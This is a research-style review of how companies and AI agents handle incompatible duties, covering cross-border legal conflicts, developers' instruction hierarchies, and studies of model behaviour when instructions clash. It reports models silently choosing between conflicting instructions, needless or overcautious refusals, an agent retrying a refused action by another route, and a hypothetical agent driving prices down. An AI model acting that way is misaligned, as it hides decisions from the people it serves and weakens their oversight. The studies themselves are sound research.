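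Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had personally approved 133. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Being asked less often did not make people more careful, at least in a session too short to tire them much. The evidence is limited because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules, and participants in that group saw an excessive action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category.

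Recorded answers can work like precedents. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes that people and AI systems retrieve similar past cases and choose which ones apply before deciding a new case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) formalizes Horty's models of precedent, in which earlier cases either force an outcome or leave the judge free to develop the law in either direction. An agent could likewise reuse an answer only when the new case favors J1 at least as strongly as the old one did, and otherwise ask again.

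The agent should check a new priority against its existing ones before adding it. In the storage example with no office rule, J1 ranks above the contract and J2 ranks above the client's instruction. Suppose one manager decides that the instruction prevails over J1, and another later decides that the contract prevails over J2. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together with the existing rankings they form a circle, so the second manager needs to see the first one's decision.

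The agent should record refusals too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If a manager refuses to let the agent e-mail the records to J1's court, the agent should record whether she objected to e-mail or to disclosure. Otherwise, it may send the records by courier even though she objected to disclosing them.

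### Judgment or blame

One argument for asking a manager is that she has options outside the graph. An agent that compares two extensions chooses between disclosing and withholding, while a manager can also ask J2's regulator for an exemption, negotiate a narrower order with J1, or stop doing business in J1 or J2. She can also explain the decision afterwards and bear its consequences, which an agent cannot do in the same way.

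The objection to asking is that it can transfer blame to someone who adds no judgment. Suppose a support worker receives a prompt about J1's order, has ten seconds to answer, and clicks "approve" as he has fifty times that day. The log records that a human authorized the disclosure, but the worker had no authority over either law, knew less about them than the agent did, and had no power to seek an exemption. His approval gives the company and the agent's developers a defense without protecting J2's customers. The log may also be inaccurate, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

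A person's feeling of control also does not show that they exercised any. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most excessive actions.

The objection is a stronger argument against asking the wrong person, or asking too often, than against asking at all. A company can test whether its reviewers add anything by withholding the agent's recommendation in some cases and checking whether their answers change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests monitoring for low-quality approvals, rotating reviewers between tasks, and removing incentives to approve by default. If reviewers still follow the recommendation every time, a published tie-breaking rule with a named manager accountable for it would assign responsibility more honestly than asking a reviewer. Reviewers could then focus on conflicts in which they know something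 the agent does not.

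## How law handles incompatible commands from two jurisdictions

Companies that hold data or trade in several countries faced conflicts like the one in the records example long before software agents did. International law ranks no state above another, so each state's legislature and courts decide when its own commands yield to foreign ones. These statutes and judgments show what happens to a company that waits, chooses which command to obey, or asks.

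### A US order and a European restriction

US Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) settled a dispute over whether US investigators could demand e-mails that a provider stores abroad. Under the act, providers of communication and cloud services must disclose data they control in response to a valid US order. Morgan Lewis' *Government Requests for Data* (2018) notes that this applies wherever the data is stored.

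Two months after Congress passed the act, the GDPR began to apply in the EU. Under its Article 48, a foreign judgment or administrative decision that demands personal data has effect only if it is based on an international agreement. The usual example is a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one state's authorities request evidence through another's. Article 48 also leaves open the other grounds for transfer in the same chapter, such as an important public interest recognized by EU or national law. Each of these grounds works like an exception that defeats A2. If none applies, the transfer breaks the GDPR, and the company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

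Under the CLOUD Act, a provider served with an order for the contents of communications has 14 days to ask a US court to modify or quash (cancel) it because of foreign law. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government", which must have an executive agreement with the United States under the act.

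The text that US Congress enacted sets a higher bar for granting the motion than for filing it. The court must find all of the following:

- Disclosure would cause the provider to violate the foreign law, so a material risk is no longer enough.
- The interests of justice, given all the circumstances, favor changing or canceling the order.
- The customer is in fact neither a US person nor a US resident.

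Few providers can use this motion, because it is available only against the laws of governments that have an executive agreement with the US. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains that each country in such an agreement removes legal barriers to the other's qualifying orders, so these governments have already agreed to remove some of the conflicts. For conflicts with other governments' laws, the act relies on a more ambiguous savings clause, according to Bitkower and Orpett. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks an EU member state could qualify but reports doubts about the EU as a whole. Without an agreement that covers its case, a provider caught between a US order and Article 48 must rely on older case law about comity, the respect that courts show for the laws of other states.

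### How US courts weigh a foreign prohibition

In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War. The trial court ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities forbade their disclosure. The company produced many documents but not all, and the trial court dismissed its suit.

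The US Supreme Court approved the order but reversed the dismissal, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and its fear of prosecution in Switzerland was a weighty excuse. The trial court could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. Swiss law did not cancel the US duty to produce the records, but it limited the penalty for not producing them. This result is close to the conflict account, on which both duties hold even though nobody can fulfil both.

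*Aérospatiale* (1987) concerned an aircraft that crashed in Iowa. Its manufacturers, two companies owned by the French state, argued that the injured people had to request evidence through the Hague Evidence Convention, because a French statute made it a crime to answer US requests directly. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French statute did not deprive US courts of the power to order disclosure. It left trial courts to weigh comity case by case. A footnote lists five relevant factors, which the Court took from a draft restatement of US foreign relations law:

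- How important the documents are to the case
- How specific the request is
- Whether the information originated in the United States
- Whether the party seeking the information has another way to get it
- How far refusal would harm important US interests, and how far disclosure would harm important interests of the state where the information is located

The factors have no fixed weights, so they do not rank the United States against France. They set a priority for one case at most, and a different request for the same company's records could produce the opposite priority.

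### Three Chinese banks

In 2017 the US government subpoenaed records from three banks headquartered in China as part of an investigation into how North Korea paid for its nuclear weapons program. The banks replied that they would face penalties under Chinese law if they produced the records directly, and offered to cooperate if the United States asked through its legal assistance agreement with China.

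The trial court considered that route futile and ordered production on March 18, 2019. According to Paul, Weiss' *Court Finds that U.S. Investigative Interests Outweigh Violation of Chinese Law*, the court treated the two countries' interests as the most important factor. It found that US national security was at stake and that disclosure would not compromise any Chinese national interest.

The banks missed the March 28 deadline. On April 10, in *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations* (2019), Chief Judge Beryl Howell of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held all three in contempt. She fined each bank $50,000 a day until it complied, but suspended the fines during the appeal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed her decision on July 30 in *In re Sealed Case*. At $50,000 a day, a bank that didn't comply for a year after the suspension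 ended would owe $18.25 million.

Bank Three had behaved much as a cautious agent would. It told the court that it had collected and preserved the records and had asked the Chinese authorities for permission to produce them. Howell replied that "preserving the subpoenaed documents is expected" and did not count doing so as substantial compliance. So an agent that does only what both jurisdictions accept can still be in full breach of the order they disagree about.

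Howell thought the banks had overstated the risk of punishment in China, and she ruled that good faith alone does not excuse contempt. The American Law Institute's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th* reports that the appeals court upheld the sanctions even assuming that the banks had acted in good faith and that China would have punished them for complying.

US courts do not always decide this way. Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019) contrasts the ruling with a 1987 case, in which the same appeals court reversed a contempt order against a bank that could produce the records only by breaking the law of the country where it kept them. A company therefore cannot be sure beforehand that a US court will put US law first.

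The bank also cannot treat the fine as a fixed price for obeying the other state. Howell chose a sum large enough to matter to multi-billion-dollar banks and warned that she might increase it. She also refused to suspend the fines while Bank One pursued all its appeals. Because contempt has to end when the grand jury does, a suspension might have let the bank outlast the investigation without paying anything, which would have settled the conflict in China's favor.

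### When withdrawal is the breach

US secondary sanctions threaten companies outside the United States with penalties for doing business with a target such as Iran. The EU responds with the Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) explains that Article 5 forbids EU companies and individuals to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex. It also covers deliberate omissions. A European company that drops an Iranian customer because of US sanctions therefore breaks EU law, while one that keeps the customer risks US penalties.

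Article 5 also lets a company ask the European Commission for authorization to comply with the US law, fully or in part. The company has to show that refusing to comply would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU. A committee of member-state representatives assists the Commission with the decision. The statute does not suspend the ban while the request is pending, so a company that stops serving the customer during that time may already be in breach.

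The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted these rules in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). Telekom Deutschland provided telecommunications services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank. In 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions, the company ended the contracts early without giving a reason. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover from its US business, according to Reuters' *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high* (2021).

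The German court that referred the case doubted that authorization protected companies well enough. As Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* summarizes its view, the Commission grants authorization restrictively, and a mere risk of economic loss is not enough to obtain it. The Court of Justice gave three main answers:

- The ban on complying with US sanctions applies even if no US authority has ordered the company to do anything.
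- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests at first sight that it did so to comply with the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason.
- A national court may annul the termination, but not if this would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. In judging this, the court should consider whether the company applied for authorization, which Telekom had not done.

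Under the judgment, whether a withdrawal breaks Article 5 depends on the reason for it. Two companies can send identical notices to the same customer, but only the one that acted because of US sanctions is in breach. An agent that records its reasons, as it should for other purposes, could therefore create evidence against its own company. Deleting the record would be a poor solution, since the company may need it to prove that it had a different reason.

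Because of the exception for disproportionate loss, a heavier US threat can also weaken the EU rule meant to counter it. The more US penalties would hurt a company, the stronger its case for ending the contract.

### The e-Evidence review, step by step

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543) has applied since August 18, 2026. It allows authorities in one member state to send a production order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another (Judge-Raza 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). The roles in the CLOUD Act example may now be reversed, with an EU authority demanding the contents of customers' messages, which US law may forbid a US provider to hand over.

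Article 17 sets out what happens if the provider thinks that the law of a country outside the EU forbids disclosure:

1. The addressee (the office or representative that received the order) preserves the data. This duty begins on receipt and does not depend on the outcome of the review.
2. It files a reasoned objection within 10 days of receiving the order, with copies for the authority that issued the order and the enforcing authority, which is in the addressee's own member state. The objection must describe the foreign law, explain why it applies and identify the conflict. It is not enough that the data are stored abroad, or that the foreign country has no similar procedure.
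3. The issuing authority reviews the order. If it still wants the data, it must ask a court in its own state to decide. The order is suspended until the review ends.
4. The court determines whether the foreign law applies and prohibits this particular disclosure. If not, it upholds the order.
5. If there is a real conflict, the court weighs the interests behind the foreign prohibition, the links between the criminal case and each jurisdiction, the provider's links to the foreign country, the investigators' need for the evidence, and the penalties that the provider may face. The first two carry particular weight.
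6. The court upholds or lifts the order. If it upholds the order, the addressee must produce the data. If it lifts the order, the issuing authority may still have the data preserved while it requests them through another channel, such as mutual legal assistance.

During the review, the court may ask the foreign country's authorities for information, but they have no vote in the decision. The Regulation particularly calls for such requests if the conflict concerns fundamental rights, national security or defense.

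The ten-day limit may be misleading in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, when the provider has only eight hours to produce the data. Article 17 refers to a general procedure in Article 10, which requires a provider that will not meet a production deadline to explain why before the deadline passes. A provider that wants to object in an emergency would therefore be safest doing so within eight hours. Article 17 sets no deadline for the court's decision.

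Under the E-Evidence Regulation, member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply with an order. Loksa writes in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* (2026) that providers can raise a conflict with foreign law but generally have no independent remedy against the order. The Regulation protects providers that comply in good faith from liability to their users, but only in the member states, so a US court could still hold the provider liable for the same disclosure.

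The three procedures give a waiting company different defaults:

| Procedure | Who decides | Time limit for filing | While the company waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act motion | A US court | 14 days | It preserves the data but generally need not produce them |
| Blocking Statute authorization | The European Commission | None | It must not comply with the US sanctions |
| e-Evidence objection | The issuing authority, then a court in the same state | 10 days | It preserves the data but need not produce them |

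PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703* notes one exception to the first default, when a US court finds that it needs the data immediately. Both disclosure procedures impose preservation as a separate duty, so preservation is not a floating conclusion here, unlike in the records example.

### What companies get from each policy

A company acts like a skeptical agent when it withdraws from a market or refuses any business that might lead to a conflict. This can work if it withdraws before a conflict arises, because J1's rule may no longer apply to it. But the company may have to withdraw further than it expects. Bank Three had no US branch, yet according to the Justia summary of *In re* (2019), US courts had jurisdiction because it held US correspondent accounts, which foreign banks use to make dollar payments. After an order arrives, refusing to act favors one jurisdiction's rule over the other's.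 The banks that produced nothing complied with Chinese law and breached the US order, and Telekom's withdrawal had the effect of complying with US sanctions.

Over-compliance is a milder form of the same policy. A company might reject every Iranian customer, even those no sanctions cover, because checking each one costs more than losing the business. The Court of Justice's first answer in *Bank Melli* limits this option, since a company can breach Article 5 without having received a US order.

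A credulous company obeys one state and accepts the other's penalty. The three banks did this too, whatever their intentions, since they followed Chinese law and risked the US fines. The policy gives a company a definite course of action, and the company can plan for a penalty with a known maximum, such as 4% of turnover. It can't plan as well for a daily fine that a judge may raise until the company complies. A judge sets a coercive fine according to what it will take to get the records, so judges in two states could each keep raising their fine above the other's.

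Authorization, a motion to quash and a reasoned objection are forms of deferral. Unlike the other policies, deferral gives the agent a chance to end the conflict without breaching either law. If a US court quashes the order in the records example, A1 disappears and the agent can withhold the records without breaking J1's law. If the Commission authorizes a company to comply with US sanctions, the EU prohibition no longer covers the authorized compliance.

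### Asking a court that belongs to one side

Deferring to a neutral authority would work whichever way it decided, but none of these procedures offers one, because no court in them has authority over both states. A US court hears the CLOUD Act motion, a court of the issuing state reviews the production order, and the Commission decides whether EU law will give way to US sanctions. By contrast, the judge who released the captain of the Sea-Watch 3 could decide between maritime law and the Italian decree because both were before an Italian court.

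The decision of J1's court therefore settles the conflict only if the company wins. If the court lifts J1's order, the company can obey J2's prohibition without defying J1. If the court upholds the order, J2's prohibition still binds the company in J2, and the company now also faces a penalty for defying a court. The decision shows only that J1's court puts J1's law first. An agent that recorded it as "J1 ranks above J2" would be wrong about J2's law, and would probably get the opposite answer from a court in J2.

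Even an unbiased court can produce this result. It may weigh J2's interests carefully, as Article 17 requires, and still be unable to release anyone from J2's law. The company can improve its position by asking J2's authorities for permission at the same time, as Bank Three did in China. The conflict ends if either state lifts its requirement.

A software agent that detects a conflict has to find an employee or lawyer who can file on behalf of the company that runs it, because it cannot file anything itself. The CLOUD Act lets a provider file the motion, Article 17 lets the order's addressee object, and the Blocking Statute lets the people and companies under its ban apply for authorization. If nobody reads the agent's message about a production order for 11 days, the company has missed the time limit for objecting, even if the agent detected the conflict on the first day. The agent should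 therefore use the legal deadline to set its own deadline for a reply, and try someone else if nobody answers.

A fine of $50,000 a day is meant to make a bank's managers reconsider, but it has no effect on an agent that nobody has told about it. The agent might keep withholding records under an old instruction while the fines accumulate.

Companies can also bring their governments into a dispute. China's Ministry of Justice wrote several letters in the banks' case, which Howell had to consider, though they did not persuade the court. When a client's instruction conflicts with a plug-in's terms of use, an agent usually has no government to write on its behalf and no statute that gives it ten days to object.

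## How language-model agents act when instructions of equal rank conflict

A language-model agent that receives two incompatible instructions relies on its developer's rules and on habits it acquired in training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules and settle many conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions, but they don't rank some sources relative to each other.

### OpenAI's chain of command

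OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. In the edition of October 27, 2025, every instruction has a level of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nothing in a conversation can override.
2. System: other rules and messages from OpenAI.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
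5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

Web pages, quoted text and the output of tools have no authority unless an instruction at one of these levels gives them some. OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own capabilities, but none to the ranking.

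The levels do not rank two instructions on the same level, so OpenAI adds further rules:

| Situation | What the model should do | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two root principles conflict | Default to inaction | Skeptical |
| Two messages on the same level conflict | Follow the later one | Credulous, with a published tie-breaking rule |
| One message contradicts itself, perhaps by mistake, and acting could be costly | Lean toward asking first | Deferral |
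| The user's intent is unclear and a safe guess is possible | Guess, state the assumption, and ask if appropriate | Credulous, with notice to the user |
| A web page or file contains an instruction that the user may have intended, with serious side effects | Ask | Deferral |

The default to inaction predates this edition. OpenAI (2025) included it in April of that year, when the top level was called "platform". Like any such default, it favors root prohibitions over root rules that require the model to act, and most root rules are prohibitions. It matches skeptical acceptance only if the model applies it to the disputed act alone, since a skeptical agent still performs its undisputed duties.

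The rule that the later message prevails makes sense when one person wrote both messages, because a user may change her mind. It works less well when two clients with a user's authority write to the agent in the same thread. Each client then has a reason to write again to override the other, just as a legislature has a reason to pass a new statute when the more recent one prevails.

Neither rule settles a conflict between laws. Under the Model Spec, a model should operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. Suppose the developer is in J1 and the user is in J2. The section on applicable law is at the system level, so the default for root principles does not cover it. Both laws apply through that section, so neither counts as the later message. The agent can still follow OpenAI's general advice to consider the overall purpose of the task and, when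 goals are unclear, to minimize expected irreversible costs. In the records example, this advice favors withholding the records, because disclosure is irreversible, but it does not determine which law prevails.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar role for Claude models. It distinguishes three "principals" whom Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Parts of the document set an order of priority. Anthropic's supplementary guidelines, for example on medical advice or cybersecurity, take priority over more general helpfulness, but should never conflict with the constitution itself.

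Anthropic gives Claude heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Like the comity factors that US courts use, these heuristics list considerations to weigh without fixing the result. A model that weighs reasons this way follows one side, as a credulous agent does, but it can explain why it chose that side. However, small differences between two cases may change the result, and outsiders cannot easily predict it.

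OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. These documents are therefore evidence of what the developers want, and experiments are needed to find out how the models behave.

### Do models mention a conflict they can detect?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, studied instructions that contradict themselves. They wrote 100 requests for e-mails, stories, reviews and similar texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o added requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote new ones that contradicted the existing requirements. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them.

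A user asks for an e-mail of exactly five sentences and, later in the same message, for one of at least ten. This is a contrary conflict, since an e-mail of seven sentences breaks both requirements. Both come from the same user, so neither has more authority than the other.

The researchers first asked 18 models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers by F1, which falls when a model misses a conflict or reports one that does not exist. On instructions with at most one conflict, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude-4.5-Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. Several models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse than chance.

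These scores obscure many false alarms. Claude-4.5-Sonnet scored 88.5% on several types of conflict, each tested with 100 conflicting instructions and conflict-free versions of them. A model gets that score if it detects all 100 conflicts and also reports a conflict in 26 of the conflict-free versions. By the same arithmetic, Gemini-1.5-Pro's 73.5% on four types corresponds to 72 false alarms.

Conflicts between requirements of different types were usually harder to detect. Claude-3.5-Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both requirements were of the same type, such as two length limits, but 74.6% when the types differed, such as a keyword and a phrase. Legal conflicts may well be harder to detect for the same reason. One statute might require a company to "retain" records while another limits how long it may "process" personal data, and an agent has to recognize that these duties conflict.

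The researchers then gave six models the conflicting instructions as ordinary tasks, without asking about conflicts. Each model received 600 instructions with one to six conflicts. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 responses into four types, and agreed with human annotators on 98% of a sample of 400:

- The model answers without mentioning a conflict.
- It points out the conflict and asks the user what to do.
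- It points out the conflict, resolves it and answers.
- It refuses for an unrelated reason.

With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude-4.5-Sonnet mentioned them most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked the user in 36% and resolved the conflict openly in 9%.

He and colleagues conclude that models fail to communicate conflicts that they can recognize. The results could also mean that models do not look for conflicts unless asked. A model that finds a contradiction when asked about it directly may not have noticed it while writing an e-mail. A model that notices conflicts but does not mention them needs to learn to report them, while one that does not look for them needs a separate check before it starts work.

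The Claude models acknowledged conflicts between instructions more often when there were more of them. Claude-3.5-Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% of cases with five or six. This is a poor pattern for agents, because a single conflict between two laws can matter far more than six conflicts over the style of an e-mail.

When a model does not mention the conflict, the four types of response do not show whether it picked one requirement or mixed the two. A five-sentence e-mail meets one requirement and a seven-sentence e-mail meets neither, but both count as the same type of response.

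### What happens when a prompt tells models to ask

He and colleagues also added a prompt that told four models to look for conflicts and ask the user about any they found. The table shows how often the models asked:

| Model | One conflict, no added prompt | One conflict, added prompt | No conflict, added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
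| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

After one prompt was added, GPT-4o went from almost always choosing silently to almost always deferring. The behavior of these models therefore depends heavily on how a developer words the instructions, and few conclusions about what GPT-4o does in a conflict would hold across applications.

Needless questions are a serious problem if conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 instructions contain a conflict. At these rates, GPT-4o would ask about 48 real conflicts and 380 imaginary ones, so about one question in nine would concern a real conflict. For Claude-3.5-Haiku, the figure would be about one in six. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that people who receive so many needless questions are likely to stop reading them carefully.

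He and colleagues consider it best for a model to ask about a conflict, because that leaves the decision to the user. For an e-mail draft, it may be better to pick one instruction and tell the user. The user gets a usable draft with a note that the model followed the five-sentence limit, and can change the draft in seconds. None of the four models did this with the added prompt, because the prompt told them to ask. An agent needs to ask first when it can't undo the action, as with disclosing the records.

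### The later requirement tends to win

He et al. studied the effect of order by placing the new requirement either before or after the one it contradicted. They tested conflicts over content, keywords and phrases, using 100 instructions for each type and position. Models were more likely to follow a requirement when it came later.

This resembles OpenAI's rule that the later message prevails, but that rule does not apply because both requirements were in the same message. A reader might still take the last requirement as a correction, which would make the habit sensible when one person writes everything. The order of two statutes in an agent's instructions, however, may depend on which file the developer pasted first, and an agent with this habit would choose between J1 and J2 on that arbitrary basis.

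The experiment does not show whether a model would make the same choice if given the same instruction twice. He and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that each model would give the same output every time. Many applications use a higher temperature, at which a model's choice may vary more.

Besides the order of the instructions, a model's bias toward certain types of constraint can decide a conflict. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether six models gave system instructions priority over user instructions. The models did so unreliably, even in simple conflicts over formatting, and strongly favored certain types of constraint regardless of which instruction was supposed to prevail. Better prompts and fine-tuning helped modestly.

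A bias strong enough to override a stated ranking could easily decide a conflict between unranked rules. Suppose a model tends to favor prohibitions over requirements. It would follow J2's ban on disclosure every time, and an observer might conclude that it had ranked J2 above J1. If J1 and J2 swapped laws, the model would follow J1 instead, which would reveal the bias.

The results also weaken the case for a remedy based on the graph of arguments, in which the company ends a deadlock by ranking its own rules above a plug-in's terms. This remedy works only if the agent applies the ranking, and the models in this study often failed to do so.

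### When principles in a specification collide

In *ConInstruct*, the user knows what she wants and has made a slip, so asking her would reveal the answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts that may have no such answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values. For each neutral request, they also generated versions in which the user leaned toward one value or the other.

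In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting claiming, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The model has to weigh following the request against the interests of the business.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A separate model call scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored or opposed each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, and most of the models disagreed on over 70,000. These proportions do not show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a tradeoff.

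Models from the same developer also disagreed. After removing similar scenarios, the researchers had 26,295 with strong disagreement among five OpenAI models, all of which were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. They then took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and asked three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with it. A majority vote decided whether an answer was acceptable:

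| Scenarios | All five answers acceptable | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most here because if five models respond in very different ways and every response breaches the specification, perhaps no response could have complied. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found such contradictions. In one, a request might serve legitimate research or cause harm. Helping breaches safety restrictions, while refusing breaches the principle of assuming best intentions.

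If both of those principles are at the top level, OpenAI's default to inaction means the model should refuse. But refusing still breaches the principle about intentions, because the default selects an action without removing either duty. Similarly, on the conflict account, an agent is in breach whichever law it follows. A judge who checks an answer against each principle separately will therefore flag the refusal too.

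Models can behave uniformly even when their rules conflict. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The refusal fits the principles on factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues think it violates a principle that the model should present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Because all five models refused, a search only for disagreement among them would miss this conflict.

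The compliance figures depend on who interprets the specification. Any two of the three judges agreed on roughly 70% of answers. In the scenarios where OpenAI models disagreed most, all five answers counted as unacceptable 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. One disputed answer gave a parent a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission. o3 was also one of the five models being assessed, so it judged some of its own answers.

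### Default preferences and refusals

The twelve models' choices between values tended to differ by developer. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency. The pattern was less clear for some values, such as social equity. These tendencies work like an unpublished, partial priority order. Two agents from different developers could therefore repeatedly disagree in the same direction, whereas the coin flips considered earlier would favor each side about equally.

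Models also differed in how they refused. In the scenarios with strong disagreement, o3 refused directly much more often than the others, while Claude models tended to explain a refusal or offer an alternative. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safer means of self-defense, and the rest only refused. The judges considered all these answers compliant, as the specification required the models to withhold the instructions but left open whether to suggest alternatives.

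A refusal can also come from software outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused many requests on biology because Anthropic runs a separate classifier that screens them. One was for a study plan in synthetic biology, a request Zhang and colleagues consider harmless. Someone who saw only the refusal might wrongly think the model had weighed two principles and found neither stronger.

### Two marketplaces with incompatible terms

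The studies by He and Zhang do not test agents that answer to two independent organizations. A hypothetical case shows what their findings could mean in that situation.

A shopkeeper sells lamps on two online marketplaces, P and Q. Each marketplace's terms require sellers to charge at least 5% less there than anywhere else. The shopkeeper tells her agent to keep both listings online and obey both marketplaces' terms. A lamp costs $100 on P and $95 on Q, so she complies with Q's terms and breaches P's.

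This is a contrary conflict, and each way of handling it has a different result:

- If the agent picks one marketplace silently, the shopkeeper may learn of the conflict only when the other suspends her account.
- If it mixes the rules by charging $97.50 on both, it breaches both.
- If it refuses to change anything, it continues to obey Q.
- If it asks, the shopkeeper can leave one marketplace or negotiate an exemption.

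Under OpenAI's rules, the marketplaces' web pages have no authority of their own, but the shopkeeper delegated some to both in a single message. The rule that a later message overrides an earlier one therefore doesn't settle the conflict between their terms. Losing an account would be a serious side effect, so the agent should ask her.

An agent that follows whichever terms it read last could do more damage than one that keeps to one marketplace's terms. It reads P's terms and lowers the price on P to $90.25, which is 5% below Q's price. On its next check it reads Q's terms and lowers the price on Q to $85.74. After ten such changes the lamp costs $56.88 on Q and about $60 on P. The agent follows a real rule each time, and nothing in the shopkeeper's instruction gives it a reason to stop.

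### How a test could tell the policies apart

Most of the evidence comes from short requests. In *ConInstruct*, the instructions average 139 words before conflicts are added, and the task is to write a text. The scenarios from Zhang and colleagues cover more serious subjects, but they are single requests with no deadline, penalty or regulator. The tested models are also getting old. OpenAI says it removed four of the five OpenAI models in the compliance test from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August. Newer models may mention conflicts more often.

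Even a test with real legal duties could mislead, because different habits can produce the same choice. If an agent withholds the records, it may favor J2, follow the last law it read, or simply have changed nothing. A tester could separate these by varying the order of the laws and whether a nightly transfer to J1 is already running:

| Agent's habit | No transfer, J1's law last | No transfer, J2's law last | Transfer running, J1's law last | Transfer running, J2's law last |
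|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors J1 | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| Favors J2 | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| Follows the last law it read | Discloses | Withholds | Discloses | Withholds |
| Changes nothing | Withholds | Withholds | Discloses | Discloses |

Each habit gives a different row, but at least two habits look the same in any single column. Repeating each condition, with the same randomness as in real use, would reveal an agent that picks by chance. Rewording the laws would show whether an agent responds to their content or to phrases such as "strictly prohibited".

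The four conditions show what an agent does, but not whether it reasons about the conflict in anything like the way argumentation theory describes. A model that discloses the records in every condition may do so without comparing {A1, A3, A5} with {A2, A4, A5}. To test whether an agent responds to the structure of the rules, a tester could add an exception to J2's secrecy law for disclosures that a foreign court compels. The exception defeats A2, so an agent that had been asking a human should now disclose without asking. If the tester instead adds an exception that does not cover the records, the agent should keep asking. An agent that passed many such tests would be responding to the same relations between rules that the graph represents, even if it never built a graph or computed an extension.
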